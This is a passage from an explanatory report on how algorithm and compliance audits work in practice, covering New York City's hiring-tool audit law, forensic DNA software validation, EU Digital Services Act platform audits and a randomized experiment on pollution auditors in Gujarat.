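Missing data can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selected 500 of 1,000 men, 450 of 1,000 women, and 100 of 400 people who did not give their sex. The published impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, which excludes those 400 people. The table shows what the ratio would have been if the auditor had known their sex.

| Who the 400 were | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
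|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 450 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| All women | 550 of 1,400 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.79 |
| All men | 450 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,400 | 1.05 |
| Half women and half men, selected at the same rate | 500 of 1,200 | 550 of 1,200 | 0.91 |
| 300 rejected women and 100 selected men | 450 of 1,300 | 600 of 1,100 | 0.63 |

If all 400 were women, the tool falls just below the four-fifths threshold. The last row is the worst case for women and is very unlikely, but the published figures do not rule it out. Only 25% of the 400 were selected, compared with 47.5% of everyone else, and an auditor should seek an explanation for that gap regardless of who the 400 were.

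A reader could not draw up this table from the published report, because the law requires the report to give the number of people left out, 400, but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues therefore considered every possibility, from none of them being selected to all of them. They assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to one group, and left the other groups' rates as published. In the example, counting all 400 as women puts the women's rate between 450/1,400 and 850/1,400, and their impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.21.

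They applied this method to every published ratio for which they knew the number of missing applicants. For 70% of the ratios, the lower limit was below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Many reports that appear to show a pass therefore contain too little information to establish one, although neither percentage is evidence of how many ratios are really below 0.8. For very small groups, such as Native Hawaiians, a modest number of missing applicants meant that the ratio could have been almost anything.

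### The agency that enforces the law

Enforcing Local Law 144 depends on someone noticing when an employer does not comply. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement over the law's first two years and, in a December 2025 report, called it "ineffective". The audit examined a public agency rather than an algorithm, but its findings show what happened to the reports after employers posted them.

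The department relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's public helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and had produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

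Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of the department, had told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. Because most test calls were misdirected, the low number was weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they do not know it assessed them. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach".

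The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, but a few disputed cases could not explain the difference between one and 17. The department had also not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

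The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review could therefore find faults in published audits but not identify employers that had published none. When the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, it was relying on a complaints process that few complaints could get through and on a review of the employers most likely to comply.

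The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check whether employers renewed their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller's staff found.

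The department has since changed direction. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city's AI strategy now stresses enforcing existing laws. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

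Stricter enforcement should produce more and better reports, but it would not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.3, because the audit law allows that. Pressure to fix such a tool has to come from discrimination law, and federal pressure is weakening. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to withdraw its guidelines. Burrows (2026), who chaired the commission under President Biden, accuses the Trump administration in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* of attacking a basic protection that helps keep job screening relevant to the job. The city's Commission on Human Rights and private plaintiffs can still act.

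### Software that interprets DNA

Local Law 144 prescribes a calculation but does not require anyone to judge the result. A US standard for testing forensic DNA software, by contrast, calls for laboratories to decide where the software works but lets them choose the method.

The software, known as probabilistic genotyping software, helps with samples that contain DNA from several people, such as a swab from a shoe. An analyst enters the sample, the DNA profile of a suspect, and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software returns a likelihood ratio:

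- the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect is one of the contributors
- divided by its probability if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not, and a ratio below 1 means that it is less probable. A ratio of 1,000 does not mean that the odds that the suspect contributed are 1,000 to 1, because those odds also depend on the other evidence in the case. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, said in 2025 that 91 US laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

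A laboratory has to test the software on its own premises before using it in real cases. Since 2020 it has been able to follow ASB 018, a standard from a body set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, April 2026) treats these tests as audits because the laboratory is supposed to assess a product that another organisation built. The paper compares the standard with five laboratory reports on STRmix, completed between 2016 and 2024. All five met the standard's formal requirements when any unclear wording was read as leniently as possible, but they fell short of the aims stated in the standard and its factsheet.

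| What the standard aims for | What its wording requires | What the laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the kinds of sample the software may analyse | Nothing explicit; it does not define "limitations" | None set such limits on the basis of the failures they saw |
| Targets for acceptable performance, set in advance | That laboratories "address" accuracy and related measures | Often called results "high" or "expected" without having stated a target |
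| A test of the analyst and the software together | An evaluation of the analyst's inputs, which can be separate from the accuracy tests | Two gave the software the true number of contributors |
| Samples like those in real cases | Samples that represent the laboratory's intended range, with no duty to state that range | None stated the range |
| Records that outsiders can check | That laboratories document the tests | Left out details of the samples and some exact results |

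In real cases, analysts have to estimate how many people contributed to a DNA sample, and the estimate strongly affects the software's result. When New York City's medical examiner tested version 2.7 of STRmix using analysts' own estimates, the analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. In several of those 25, the software's result was wrongly evidence against a true contributor's presence. A laboratory that enters the true number in its tests will miss this kind of error, so its results make the whole process look more accurate than it is.

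The same New York report said that, for some other errors, a trained analyst would notice something odd and run the software again. Analysts may do so, but the laboratory had not tested this. Maryland's state police found false positives in up to 1.3% of comparisons and false negatives in up to 16%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but their report did not say what rate would have been unacceptable. Maryland's main accuracy test used only 17 five-person mixtures, while New York's used 40. Even if the software had made no mistakes on 17 randomly chosen mixtures, it could still fail on about one such mixture in six.

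Some laboratories agreed to report any likelihood ratio within a certain range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. This keeps weak results out of court but doesn't prevent strong results that are wrong, which are more dangerous for a defendant.

The reports also raise doubts about who did the testing. According to a memo at the start of Colorado's report, ESR, the organisation behind STRmix, supplied the summary and the data files. If ESR also ran the tests, the tests do not meet the first condition of an audit, and the people who entered the estimates may not have been the analysts who would later handle real cases. The standard does not forbid this, because it seldom specifies who must carry out each step.

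Jin and colleagues have evidence from only five of the estimated one hundred or so such reports, all from a public collection that laboratories join voluntarily. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland claims to have followed it. A laboratory inspector might also read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the researchers frequently testify about this kind of software in criminal trials, so they know the field well but are not detached from it. The study shows that the standard's wording permits poor testing, and that laboratories that finished testing before 2020 would have had to change little or nothing to comply, but it cannot show that most laboratories test badly.

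Compliance can matter a great deal for DNA software, because judges decide whether the jury hears the evidence. In two federal cases, *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. This is how an audit should work, and it shows that some laboratories set limits. But a judge cannot enforce a limit that the laboratory never set. In another federal case, *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

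### The case for requiring audits anyway

Both sets of rules have created records that outsiders can check. Researchers found the random scores, the shared results and the impossible ratios because employers had to post their reports. The city's enforcement agency had no list of its own and worked from researchers' lists. The Comptroller's staff then used the same published audits to show that the agency had missed most of the problems. Before the law, HireVue could require readers of its audit to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but now anyone can read and criticise its customers' reports. Outsiders could also criticise the five DNA reports because they were public, but they still can't read most of the others.

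The main counterargument is that a bad audit can be worse than none, because people take it as clearance. NBC News reported in 2023 that New York companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", but the law has never required this. An applicant who believed the report might trust a tool that nobody had tested on real people. The danger is greater in a courtroom, where a defendant's liberty may depend on whether a judge looks beyond a laboratory's claim to have followed a standard.

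Some repairs to the rules would be easy. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register, a standard format with version numbers and dates, a ban on overwriting old reports, and results at the cut-offs employers actually use. They also recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, which would have supplied the missing 100 in the example above. Jin and colleagues want standards to specify who must do each step and to require laboratories to state, before they test, what they will count as a failure. They warn against letting the people who must follow the standards write them, since laboratories have good reason to prefer requirements that fit what they already do.

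Gerchick and colleagues would go further and require employers to register an audit before they use a tool. Registration would make it harder for an employer to commission an audit and then withhold an unfavorable result. It would work only if the city also changed the definition of a covered tool, because an employer can still avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview.

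## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to respond in writing to their auditors' recommendations. New York's law on hiring tools does not require this of employers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also investigate and fine these platforms. By the end of 2025, 19 platforms and search engines had published two rounds of audits, and the Commission had begun to rule on some of the obligations the auditors had assessed.

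### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for a yearly audit of whether they meet the Act's obligations and any voluntary codes they have signed. Some obligations are administrative, such as publishing a point of contact, but several concern algorithms. A platform must explain the main factors its recommender systems (the software that decides what each user sees) use, and offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. It must also assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and take measures to reduce them.

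The platform chooses its auditor. The Commission's detailed rules, published on EUR-Lex, define the auditor as an organisation that the platform "has contracted", so these are second-party audits. To limit the platform's influence, the Act bars auditors from accepting a fee that depends on the result, auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or auditing a platform to which they sold non-audit services in the previous 12 months (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). They also need expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. The firm that audits a platform's accounts is still eligible. The sentence allowing this was added after the first draft of the rules (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*).

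For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor must have "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. Under the rules set out in BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), a single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach an opinion must explain why.

If the audit is not fully positive, the platform has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an "audit implementation report". Under Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must state in this report what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problem.

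### What the first two rounds contain

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits published in late 2024. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. A year later, 23 platforms and search engines published reports, which KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares with the first round. KPMG is partly reviewing its own work, and it has an interest in showing that these audits are useful.

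Between the two rounds, the share of positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages exclude obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. The share of overall opinions that were negative hardly changed, going from 84% to 83%. One failure among dozens of obligations is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so it is a poor measure of how well a platform did.

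The opinions on particular obligations are more informative. This table gives KPMG's figures for six of them in the second round, with rounding.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks every year | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
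| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Give researchers access to public data | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |
| Offer recommendations not based on profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Auditors were most willing to give a negative opinion on duties they could check case by case, such as sending notices on time. On systemic risks, they mostly added comments or gave no opinion. Albert found the first-round recommendations on these risks generally vague and procedural. For example, in at least three audits, the auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to carry out a new risk assessment, which platforms must do before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They did not say whether any particular feature had needed a new assessment.

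A positive opinion also depends on how the auditor interpreted the obligation. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. However, the audit made these definitions public, so other people can now criticise them.

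The audit reports often describe tests in too little detail for readers to judge them. EY wrote that it had inspected "a submission" through Facebook's system for reporting illegal content and confirmed that Facebook sent a receipt. If that means one submission, a system that failed to send a receipt 95% of the time would still have had a 5% chance of passing.

The auditors were most cautious about the algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements by KPMG and Deloitte. EY did inspect the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender systems, to check that YouTube's public explanation listed the right factors. A positive opinion on that obligation therefore means that the explanation matches the software, not that the software is safe for teenagers or hard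 for propagandists to exploit.

### Obligations under investigation

Auditors often withheld an opinion because the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, by Zornetta's count, they did so on 53 obligations: 19 at AliExpress, 14 each at Facebook and Instagram, and six at TikTok. They gave no opinion on another 57 for lack of evidence, and 48 of those were at Booking.com and Zalando.

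The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold opinions in many such cases. It reasoned that the Commission might have important evidence that the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being sued or disciplined if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel finds no legal basis for leaving obligations under investigation out of an audit, since Article 37 does not exempt them and EY acknowledged that Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors' best legal argument is probably Article 37(5), which lets them leave out anything they could not audit if they explain why. But an investigation does not prevent auditors from testing a platform, and in any audit they may lack evidence that someone else holds. The audit rules also require auditors to test algorithmic systems when they have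 reasonable doubts about compliance. Holznagel argues that an official investigation should raise such doubts, so it is a reason to test more.

### X changes its auditor

FTI's audit of X showed that an auditor could reach conclusions about a platform while the European Commission was investigating it. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risks. FTI still assessed X's obligations on those risks, and it was the only first-round auditor to give any platform a negative opinion on such obligations.

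In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI found that X had not carried out a full risk assessment of each recommender system. X also had not assessed the risks of its policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X treated this policy only as a way to reduce harm, while FTI wanted it to consider whether the policy could also cause harm. FTI added that it could collect only limited evidence because X treated some information as commercially or legally privileged.

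X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. According to Albert, X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the second round.

BDO considered 75 obligations. It gave no opinion on the ten that the Commission was investigating, including those on systemic risks. For another 14, it assessed only the design of X's procedures, because no relevant event had been reported during the ten months of the audit. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and the absence of any reported event is surprising for a platform of X's size. The remaining 51 opinions were positive or positive with comments. BDO made no negative findings, but it labelled its overall opinion negative because of the ten obligations on which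 it gave no opinion.

Albert suggests that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold opinions. The sequence of events fits that explanation but does not establish X's motive, and changing auditors can be a healthy practice. AliExpress was the only other platform of the 19 in the first round to change auditors. It seems to have moved from KPMG to FTI, judging by a report that Zornetta cites, so FTI's severity did not deter every client.

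### Checking auditors against the Commission

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaching transparency obligations. One reason, according to KPMG, was X's advertising archive. The Act requires platforms to keep a public archive of the ads they show, with details including who paid for each ad, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. The Commission found that X's archive lacked essential data and that X had put up barriers to using it.

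FTI had reached a different conclusion in August 2024. It went through the information that the archive must contain and stated that X complied. The two conclusions were closer on access. FTI warned that users might find the archive impractical and recommended a better search function and smaller downloads, but it treated these as improvements to a compliant system. BDO, the second auditor, gave no opinion on the archive.

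The disagreement does not prove that FTI made a mistake. FTI's audit covered the year to 23 August 2024, while the Commission's investigation ran from December 2023 to December 2025, so X could have changed the archive after FTI examined it. The two also worked to different standards. FTI defined reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee", whereas the Commission has to defend its legal finding if X challenges it in court. Even so, whether an archive contains the required data is one of the easier questions in these audits, because anyone can open the archive and look. An auditor's positive opinion on a more open-ended question, such as systemic risk, therefore deserves less confidence.

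Platforms have two separate duties to give researchers access to data. The first is to give officially vetted researchers data that the public cannot see. FTI found X prepared to do this, but nobody had yet made a request. The second is to let researchers use data that is already public. Zornetta cites a press report that FTI judged X compliant with this duty as well, although the Commission preliminarily charged X with breaching it.

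FTI was more critical of X on deceptive design, which the Commission was also investigating. FTI found that X had no reliable process for detecting "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users. This finding is about X's procedures and does not establish whether a particular button or label on X misleads people.

A comparison is also impossible for Facebook and Instagram, because EY's first-round audits gave no opinion on whether either service had properly assessed or reduced its systemic risks. EY could have examined Meta's risk assessments years before the Commission reached a preliminary finding on them, but the Commission had opened its case in April 2024. The finding, announced on 3 December 2026, was that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*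 (2026) says that these ads were shown billions of times in the EU, and that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding.

By January 2026, only three of the Commission's investigations under the Act had ended, one with the fine for X and two with binding commitments by TikTok and LinkedIn. Three cases are too few to estimate how often auditors are right. More decisions will not help much if auditors keep withholding opinions during investigations, because an auditor and the Commission will then seldom judge the same obligation. The main exceptions will be cases that the Commission opens after an audit has finished.

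### The market for audits and the duty to reply

Terzis and colleagues anticipated several of these problems before the first reports appeared. They argue that the Act leaves important terms undefined, which lets the auditors define them. The large accounting firms were well placed to take that role because they already worked for most big companies and had helped to shape the language of auditing, including the phrase "reasonable assurance". Accountants have helped to create this kind of work before. Deloitte and Waterhouse, whose names two of the firms still carry, helped to write Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1868, which required a form of bookkeeping in which their firms specialised.

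In their account, a platform first proposes the benchmarks for its own audit. An auditor who finds a benchmark weak can comment on it, but this is unlikely to turn a positive opinion into a negative one. The platform adjusts the benchmark for the following year, and over time these private exchanges set the industry's standard, with little input from researchers and campaign groups. Platforms may also choose auditors whose benchmarks suit them, and Article 37(5) gives auditors a way to avoid questions that are hard to standardise.

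Much of this proved correct. Three accounting firms dominated the first round, and EY used Meta's own definitions. But auditors withheld many opinions because of investigations, not because the questions were too complex. They have also given paying clients negative opinions, at least on procedural duties. Terzis and colleagues asked whether a large firm would hesitate to fail Meta's or Google's recommender systems. In the second round, no auditor gave any platform a negative opinion on its recommender system obligations. This could reflect such hesitation, or platforms may have improved.

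A defender of the Act can reply that it closes part of the gap between finding a problem and fixing it. The platform has to accept each recommendation or explain its refusal. The Commission can read that explanation and can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The next year's auditor can then test whether a promised change worked. Outsiders also know that X rejected FTI's recommendations, and the reasons it gave, only because the Act required X to explain itself.

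Some of the second-round results support this reply. Negative opinions on how platforms process reports of illegal content fell from 36% to 14%, and those on how they explain restrictions to users fell from 26% to 5%. Platforms may have fixed what their auditors criticised, but the second round also included four new platforms, and X's negative opinions all disappeared when it changed auditor. KPMG says there is little evidence so far that the corrections to content moderation last. It counted opinions but not how many recommendations platforms accepted, so its figures cannot show how often the duty to reply led platforms to fix a problem.

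Other results got worse. The share of negative opinions on whether platforms told people what happened to their reports rose from 15% to 43%. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round but the highest share of any platform in the second, although it kept the same auditor. That share may be exaggerated, because its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act and KPMG applied it to every obligation within that article.

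X's case shows that a platform can meet the duty to reply without fixing anything. X cited the Commission's investigation as a reason for refusing FTI's recommendations, and BDO then cited the same investigation as its reason for not retesting the obligations they concerned. BDO also said it had not examined X's implementation report. Article 37 requires a platform to justify a refusal but does not specify who decides whether the justification is good enough.

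The Commission could fix some of these problems without a new law. It could tell auditors to stop skipping obligations under investigation, as Holznagel recommends. Terzis and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a list of the kinds of information auditors should always receive, and require auditors to list any documents a platform refused to hand over.

The Commission can also act without an audit. The online marketplace Temu had published no audit report by December 2025. In October 2026, Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported that the EU had accepted the company's corrective plan, after a fine of €200 million.

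## Experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

Large platforms in the European Union and employers in New York City choose and pay their own auditors. The records of those audits can't show how much this affects the findings, because there is no comparable group of platforms or employers whose auditors somebody else chose. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues created such a group among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they changed how half of the factories in their sample got their pollution auditors, then measured the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution.

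### Why a hired auditor may be lenient

A company that can pick its auditor has reason to pick one whose reports cause no trouble, so a reputation for leniency attracts business. A lenient auditor can also charge less if it has agreed on the result with the client in advance, because it can then skip most of the work. An honest competitor has to charge more, and the client will like its report less.

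A simple calculation shows when a false report pays. Let V be the profit an auditor expects from keeping a client happy, q the chance that someone discovers a false report, and L the auditor's loss if they do:

- a false report pays if V > q × L
- with V = $100,000 and L = $1 million, it pays unless q is above 10%

Many auditors would not lie even if they stood to gain from it. But the formula separates three things a regulator can change: what the auditor gains by pleasing the client, the chance that a lie is discovered, and what the auditor loses if it is.

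A client can also get a favourable report from an auditor who writes nothing false, by limiting the audit to the parts of a system that work well or by withholding the records that would reveal a problem. If the contract has a confidentiality clause, the auditor may be unable to correct a press release that exaggerates the result.

Auditors may also be lenient without intending to be. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who suggest that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Someone auditing a hiring tool has to decide which year's applicants to use, what to do with incomplete records and whether to mention a small gap. If each doubtful decision favors the client, the report can be badly wrong even though the auditor believes it. Fines do little to correct a bias the auditor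 hasn't noticed. A second team with no ties to the client is more likely to catch it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a scheme introduced by the Gujarat High Court has required the state's more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a certified firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

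The scheme had formal safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a much tighter limit than the ten years the EU allows platforms. The regulator could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and plant owners all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, which should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

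The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who repeated the measurements | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings, without warning |
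| What accuracy earned | Nothing | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. The researchers set the accuracy payments by comparing each auditor's readings with the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

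Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not know that measurements could be repeated. The figures below are sums of the paper's regression estimates, so they are approximate.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
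| According to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' readings for dust and soot from boiler chimneys still fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' dust readings were in that narrow band just below the legal limit. Repeat measurements put only 19% in the band and 59% above the limit, where the auditors had reported 7%. These results ruled out the innocent explanation that plants were spending just enough on filters to stay legal.

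Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement was not due to more honest firms signing up for the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of this difference came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

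The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

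### What the experiment can credit

The random assignment supports a conclusion only about the four changes together. Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three as a package and had too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment cannot show whether central payment or random selection would have worked alone.

They do offer some weaker evidence about the individual parts. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. That timing is consistent with an effect of the pay, but something else could have changed at those plants that season. Repeat measurements may also matter on their own. When the colleges began checking plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently been checked started to report more accurately at those plants too.

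The changes probably depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, an assigned auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. If the plant still chooses its auditor, an auditor can profit from a reputation for leniency even if its work is sometimes checked. In the formula, assignment and a flat fee remove most of V, repeat measurements raise q, and better pay raises L because the auditor has more to lose.

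The Gujarat experiment only partly tests the psychological account. Auditors who had worked closely with plants did change their reports when their incentives changed, so incentives could counter the influence of those ties. But much of the misreporting seems to have been fabricated, so the experiment provides less evidence about auditors who take every measurement and then give the client the benefit of the doubt.

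The study lasted two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors had it run longer. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, but adjusting for this made little difference to the main results on auditors' honesty. Under the old rules, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to file nothing, much as New York employers may withhold audits with low impact ratios.

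### From smokestacks to software

Algorithmic audits have almost the same conflict of interest as the pollution audits in Gujarat, but the remedy carries over less well because Gujarat's regulations had already settled some questions that are still open for software. Every auditor there measured a set list of pollutants with standard equipment, filled in the same form and sent it to the regulator. A company that buys an audit of its hiring tool can often negotiate the scope and keep the report to itself. Having someone else choose and pay the auditor will not achieve much if the company can still do this.

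Repeating an audit could be cheaper for software than for a chimney's emissions. A second team can send the same inputs to the same model, or recalculate an impact ratio from the original applicant records, without a site visit. The team needs preserved copies of the data and the version tested, which auditees often do not keep. A repeat test also confirms only that the first auditor measured correctly. If the measure was a poor one, the test will reproduce the same misleading number. Poor measures are a bigger problem for AI than for water pollution. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by staff at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, says that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remains "notoriously difficult".

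New York could still use the researchers' test for suspicious results. If many published impact ratios fell just above the four-fifths threshold, auditors might be altering the figures, or vendors might have tuned their tools to pass. To find out which, someone the employer had not hired would have to repeat the calculation, as the colleges did with the dust measurements.

Random assignment also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and the work was routine. Few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. They also say that in a market with a few large firms, each has more of a reputation to protect, but they consider the recent history of American finance proof that reputation is not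 enough.

### What other industries have tried

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) reviews how audits work in finance, food, health care and other fields. Apart from the Gujarat experiment, most of the evidence it cites on independence is observational, so clients who got lenient auditors may have differed in other ways. Still, the findings mostly agree.

Car owners are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell owners other services pass more cars that exceed the limits. One study found that accountants did worse audits for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron before Enron was found to have overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Selling other services does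 not always have this effect. Another study found no loss of quality in the independent expert reports that accountants write for takeover targets.

Familiarity with the client also seems to matter. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories found that auditors were more lenient at factories they had inspected before. Credit raters were also less accurate when they dealt directly with the client. The evidence for forcing companies to change auditors is mixed. A new auditor brings a fresh look but lacks what the old one had learned. For example, someone new to auditing a large platform's housing advertisements might need months to understand how its data fit together.

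Every scheme in the review that lets the auditee choose and pay the auditor also requires the auditor to be accredited in some form. Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, but Gujarat's regulator had also certified all of its auditors, and they still reported hundreds of readings that later measurements contradicted.

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit public companies and can discipline them. Companies still hire and pay their auditors, so the reform mainly makes poor auditing more likely to be caught and raises the penalty for it. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than auditors it could not. The board could not inspect the second group mostly because foreign governments kept it out. Auditors in those countries may also differ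 for other reasons, but the result is consistent with what happened in Gujarat when the colleges began repeating measurements.

For AI audits, Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. They also want an oversight board that can set the scope of audits, punish auditors who break the rules, and decide whether auditors must rotate and whether they may sell other services to the same clients.

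### HireVue's audit

ORCAA's 2021 audit of HireVue had none of these protections. HireVue controlled the scope of the work and decided how the public would hear about it.

| Part of the audit | What happened |
|---|---|
| Examined | HireVue's documentation for one of its candidate assessments |
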